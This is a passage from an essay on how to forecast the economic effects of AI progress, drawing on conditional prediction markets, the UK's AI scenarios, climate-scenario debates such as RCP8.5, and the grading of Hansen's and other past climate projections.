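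An easier remedy is to time the vote carefully. If legislators vote right after reading the prices, and traders already know everything the legislators know, traders learn nothing new about the danger from the vote. In the example, traders who had seen alarming evidence would price the contracts at 30 cents with the law and 40 cents without it. After reassuring evidence, the prices would be 6 and 8 cents. In both cases, the lower price with the law correctly indicates that the law reduces the danger.

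Earlier prices can still mislead, even if the market determines the decision. Suppose a market determines which of two coins is flipped, and a bet on heads pays $1. The first coin lands heads 60% of the time. The second has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability, and everybody will find out which before trading closes. The second coin will be flipped only if it has two heads, so a bet on it is worth almost $1 today, although the coin has only a 50% chance of landing heads. Its price will be correct by the close of trading. Governments, however, often have secret information about the matters they decide, and even a well-timed vote can reveal some of it.

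People can also deliberately manipulate conditional markets. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* discusses markets that compare the value of a tradable asset if a proposal passes with its value if the proposal fails. A proposer could promise to buy the asset at a high price if her proposal passes, which would raise the "pass" price even if the proposal was worthless. The post concludes that such markets can't run safely unless people review the proposals.

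Random decisions and careful timing both require a decision-maker, such as a legislature voting on a licensing law. Nobody decides whether AI progress will be slow or rapid, so neither remedy is available for a market on growth conditional on rapid progress.

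## Scenarios without probabilities, and how past projections were checked

The UK government has written detailed scenarios of AI progress without estimating how likely any of them is. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives departments a common set of futures to test their plans against. The office, which advises ministers on science, worked on the scenarios with the AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

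The scenarios follow three trajectories for AI's abilities. If progress slows, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks by 2030. If progress continues on its current trend, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. If progress takes off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all of them. The office then wrote five scenarios and scored each from 1 to 5 on six axes:

| Scenario | Progress | Capability | Wide access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
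| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow Burn | Slows | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | Slows | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Takes off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores are relative to the plausible range for 2030, so AI with a capability score of 1 is still much better than today's.

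Two of the UK scenarios, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, have the same capability score but very different economies. In the first, people stay involved in most tasks, unemployment is stable and the economy booms. In the second, unemployment reaches recession levels, and weak consumer demand cancels out nearly all the growth that AI would otherwise have brought. FRI's three scenarios describe only capabilities and leave the forecaster to predict the economic consequences. The UK scenarios are more useful for seeing how the same technology could lead to different outcomes, but they don't show which outcome economists expect.

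FRI's scenario probabilities can't be applied to the UK's scenarios, because the two sets of descriptions are too different. Even on the UK's slowest trajectory, AI outperforms expert software engineers and writes nearly all code, which goes well beyond FRI's slow scenario. But robots on that trajectory can do only repetitive precision work, as in FRI's slow scenario.

### Choosing five futures

The office first wrote AI scenarios in 2023, with help from more than 70 experts. It chose five major uncertainties and two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. After it removed the implausible ones, 13 remained, and the experts voted for the five most diverse and informative. For the 2026 edition, the office made job displacement a separate uncertainty and rewrote the scenarios. It held workshops with 13 departments and other government bodies and took advice from 16 outside experts,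 including Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and the economist Anton Korinek.

The experts in 2023 voted on which futures were worth thinking about, so the number of scenarios of each kind doesn't show how probable that kind is. The earlier edition, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), has titles such as "AI Disrupts the Workforce" and "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge". The new edition adds "Augmented Growth" to balance risks and opportunities. Readers who count scenarios may conclude that the outlook has improved, although nobody estimated probabilities for either edition.

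The office says that likelihoods are outside the report's scope, but some of its findings imply them. For example, it expects the market for the most advanced AI to remain highly concentrated. That makes Open Frontier, the scenario where many companies and countries compete, less likely than the others, though the office doesn't say by how much.

### The planner's case

Leaving out probabilities makes sense if the aim is to find plans that work in many futures. In *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) call the usual approach "predict-then-act", in which experts estimate probabilities and a government then chooses the policy with the best expected result. They argue that this can backfire under "deep uncertainty", when people don't know or can't agree on how a system works, how likely its inputs are or how to value the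 results. They suggest starting with the available policies and looking for the conditions in which each would fail.

Suppose a ministry is choosing between three retraining plans. The costs below are invented and cover the program plus the harm from any unemployment it fails to prevent.

| Plan | Cost if AI progress is slow | Cost if AI progress is rapid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No new program | £0 | £20 billion |
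| Small program that can expand | £1 billion | £7 billion |
| Large program now | £6 billion | £4 billion |

The small program costs at most £3 billion more than the best plan for whichever scenario happens. The large program could cost up to £6 billion more, and no program up to £16 billion more. If these are the only two scenarios, the small program also has the lowest expected cost when the chance of rapid progress is between about 7% and 62.5%. A minister who believes the chance is 14% and an adviser who believes it is 50% can therefore agree on the small program despite their disagreement about AI.

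But the ministry still has to decide whether the chance is above 7%. Someone who puts it at 2% should prefer no new program. Lempert and colleagues accept that this judgment is needed, and their method ends with a few probabilities, such as how likely severe climate damage would have to be before a government should change its strategy. Smith and Stern (2011) similarly argue that governments can manage climate risks even when they lack the probabilities needed to calculate expected benefits.

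### The forecaster's case

People who receive scenarios without probabilities tend to supply their own. When the UK's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the government's scenarios, it took advanced AI as given and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, effectively giving no weight to the two scenarios in which progress slows. Advanced AI may well put the most strain on a health service, but a hospital that relies on AI to cover a staff shortage is in most trouble if AI falls short, and the department can't test for that with these three scenarios.

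Climate researchers argued about the same problem in 2001. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions for the 21st century. According to the IPCC report that introduced them, scenarios help people assess systems that are unpredictable or poorly understood, but nobody could say how likely each one was. From these scenarios, the IPCC projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C over a century. The top of its previous range had been 3.5°C, and it couldn't say how likely 5.8°C was.

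The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected that people would pick scenarios arbitrarily or assume they were all equally likely. According to the IPCC's (2007) volume on impacts, his side argued that experts should estimate the probabilities because they have techniques for controlling well-known biases, and decision-makers would otherwise make the estimates without those techniques. The IPCC's (2007) volume on mitigation reports two attempts to estimate probabilities. One put 90% of the probability on warming between 1.1 and 4.5°C. The other gave a range of 1.7 to 4.9°C, but it treated the emissions scenarios as equally likely, as Schneider had warned people would.

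Grubler and Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the scenarios, took the opposite view in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They wanted researchers to study all the potential outcomes rather than guess which was most likely. Grubler and others later argued that no method of assigning probabilities to a century of social and economic change was widely enough accepted. Emissions also depend on political choices, and a minister who reads that deep cuts have a 5% chance might stop trying to achieve them.

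Another objection was that any exact scenario has a probability close to zero, because the future could differ from it in many details. Suraje Dessai and Mike Hulme pointed out that a scenario can stand for a cluster of similar futures, and that people can judge one cluster more likely than another. FRI's best-match rule treats each scenario as such a cluster.

Schneider's case is stronger for AI in 2030 than it was for emissions in 2100. Five years of technical progress is hard to forecast, but forecasters can draw on recent trends and will soon learn how well they did. The UK's five scenarios couldn't have probabilities that add up to 100%, because they overlap and the world could move from one to another. They also assume the UK government does nothing in response. But the three capability trajectories are nearly mutually exclusive, so the office could have asked its experts how likely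 each one was and still used all five scenarios to test plans.

Experts can make such judgments even about emissions. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2019) collected them in *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely*, whose title states their conclusion.

### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

Readers can mistake an extreme scenario for a forecast when its label is misleading. In 2009, Schneider's *The worst-case scenario* called the IPCC's most fossil-intensive scenario "business as usual", although the IPCC considered all its scenarios equally sound.

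People came to use the same phrase for RCP8.5, the highest of four pathways that climate modelers adopted around 2010. The 8.5 is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square meter. When modelers chose RCP8.5, it was near the 90th percentile of published scenarios without climate policy. But it was the pathway with the least climate policy of the four, so many researchers and journalists described it as what would happen if governments did nothing, and then as where the world was heading. Modelers had good reason to use it often, because strong warming makes the effects of climate change easier to distinguish from natural variation.

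Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticized the use of RCP8.5 as the expected course in *Nature* in January 2020. They argued that the scenario generally requires coal use to grow fivefold by 2100, and that existing policies would likely lead to about 3°C of warming, compared with nearly 5°C in RCP8.5. They still thought it could be useful for exploring extreme risks.

Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues replied later that year that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had been within 1% of RCP8.5's, closer than to those of any of the other three pathways. They considered RCP8.5 the best choice for studying risks up to the middle of the century. Hausfather and Peters answered that the match depended on emissions from land use, which are hard to measure, and that fossil fuel emissions were falling below the pathway. A good match over 15 years is also weak evidence about how much coal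 people will burn in 2080. A better argument for RCP8.5 is that thawing permafrost and other natural sources could add carbon that the emissions pathways leave out, though this justifies studying the risk without showing that it is likely.

Probabilities would likely have made RCP8.5 harder to misread, but they don't prevent mistakes, as Semafor's piece on the economists' study showed. Readers could also misread the UK's middle trajectory, because "Progress continues" sounds like the default, though the office never says it is more likely than a slowdown.

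### Grading a projection with the wrong inputs

A climate projection can be wrong because the model misrepresents the climate or because its assumed emissions were wrong. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, explains that a model with perfect physics would still have projected too much warming if it assumed 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide in 2020, as some did. The actual level was just over 410.

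Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), separated the two kinds of error in 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001. They first compared projected with observed warming, and counted a projection as consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero. Ten projections were consistent, four had too much warming and three had too little.

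They then compared warming with its drivers, using this formula:

Implied warming from doubled carbon dioxide = 3.7 × change in temperature ÷ change in forcing

Forcing is the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other drivers, measured in watts per square meter. The 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Hausfather and colleagues calculated the result for each projection from its assumed forcing, and for the real world from estimates of actual forcing. If a model's assumed forcing and projected warming were both twice the actual values, the two results would match.

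After this adjustment, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. Five that had failed now passed, but a 1970 projection by J. Murray Mitchell that had passed now failed. It overestimated how much carbon dioxide warms the climate and left out other greenhouse gases. These two errors roughly cancelled out, so the warming it projected had been about right.

The improvement from 10 to 14 may overstate how much the adjustment helped. Estimates of past forcing are uncertain, which widens the confidence intervals and makes it easier for a projection to pass. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 means perfect agreement and anything below 0 means assuming no change would have done better. The average score was 0.69 both before and after the adjustment.

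James Hansen's 1988 projections are the closest parallel to FRI's scenarios, because he used one model to project warming under three assumptions about emissions.

| Hansen's scenario | Assumed forcing | Projected warming | Skill before adjustment | Skill after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, high emissions | Grew 97% faster than it really did | Too high | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| B, "most plausible" | Grew 27% faster than it really did | Too high | 0.48 | 0.79 |
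| C, drastic cuts | Roughly constant after 2000 | Too low | 0.66 | 0.28 |

Scenario B overestimated warming by about 54%. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 to adjust for forcing leaves an excess of about 21%, which is within the uncertainty, so critics who cited scenario B as proof of a bad model were mostly objecting to its assumed emissions. Scenario C failed even after the adjustment, although it came from the same model as the other two. The adjustment assumes that temperature rises in proportion to forcing, so it can correct for moderately wrong inputs but fails when the assumed path is very different from the real one.

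The IPCC's *Assessing past projections of global temperature change*, a chart in a later assessment, makes the same two comparisons for some of these projections.

### A forecast that assumes an interest rate

Central banks also publish conditional forecasts. In November 2022, the Bank of England forecast inflation for two paths of its interest rate. If the rate followed the path financial markets expected, peaking at around 5.25%, inflation would be well below the bank's 2% target in two years. If the rate stayed at 3%, inflation would be close to the target.

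The rate reached 5.25% in August 2023, and inflation was 2.5% in December 2024. The forecast to grade is the one for the markets' path, and it was too low. The forecast for a constant 3% rate was closer to actual inflation, but the rate did not stay at 3%. If it had, inflation would have been even higher, according to the bank's view of how interest rates work. A full check would also adjust for energy prices, because the bank had assumed a path for them.

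Economists studying AI could easily make the same mistake in 2030. Suppose the panel decides that AI progress was rapid, and growth turns out to have been 2.6% a year. That matches the median economist's forecast for moderate progress, but it should be compared with the 3.3% forecast for rapid progress.

### What a check in 2030 would need

A similar check of the AI forecasts would first need a record of how capable AI had become. METR's time horizons could be part of that record, but it would also have to cover robots, research and creative work. To avoid arguments later, someone should choose the tests now and keep using them, or at least run old and new tests on the same systems whenever the tests change.

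It would also need a rule for uneven progress. One could be based on the economists' study, in which each respondent divided 100 points among the five indicators of AI progress. A panel in 2030 could score each indicator as 0 for slow, 0.5 for moderate or 1 for rapid. The average of these scores, weighted by a respondent's points, would be the overall level of progress. Straight lines drawn between that respondent's growth forecasts for the three scenarios would then give the forecast for that level.

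For example, suppose problem-solving and creativity reach the rapid level, research and agency reach the moderate level, and robotics reaches only the slow level. A respondent who gave each indicator 20 points would get an overall score of 0.6. If her growth forecasts were the economists' medians of 2.0% for the slow scenario, 2.6% for the moderate and 3.3% for the rapid, her forecast for this mixed outcome would be 2.74%. Another respondent with the same growth forecasts who gave robotics 60 points and the other indicators 10 each would get a score of 0.3 and a forecast of 2.36%.

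But straight lines might be wrong. Automating nine tenths of a job could make a worker more productive, while automating the last tenth could eliminate the job. It would be better to ask forecasters in advance about several mixed outcomes, such as rapid progress in software with slow progress in robotics. Asking afterwards wouldn't work, because they would already know how fast the economy had grown. Climate scientists can avoid this problem by rerunning an old model with the actual emissions.

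Even with these rules, the growth figure for 2025 to 2029 would be a weak test. Hausfather and colleagues left a 2007 projection out of their main analysis because ten years of observations were too few, and the AI forecasts cover only five years in one country. The difference between 2.36% and 2.74% is also small compared with the range of 1.2% to 5.5% that the median economist gave for rapid progress. Checking the study's other outcomes would help, but they are not fully independent tests, since a single recession could affect many of them at once.

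The climate method also depends on physics that has no equivalent for AI. Scientists can convert the effects of carbon dioxide, methane and other drivers into watts per square meter, and a well-tested theory connects that total to temperature. There is no common unit for adding better novels to better plumbing robots, and economists disagree about how either would affect growth. The climate formula also has a known baseline, because temperature isn't expected to change if that total stays the same, apart from natural variation. The economy would grow without any AI progress, by an amount nobody can observe. If growth is 2.7%, economists can still disagree about whether AI contributed a full percentage point or nothing.

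Without an agreed theory, it is also unclear which errors are excusable. A forecaster who expected 4% growth could blame slow adoption, a trade war or a fall in immigration, and with enough such adjustments, any forecast would look correct. The economists had to predict adoption themselves, so a check of their forecasts should adjust for capabilities but not for adoption. The UK scenarios score adoption separately, so a forecast based on one of them could be adjusted for both capabilities and adoption.
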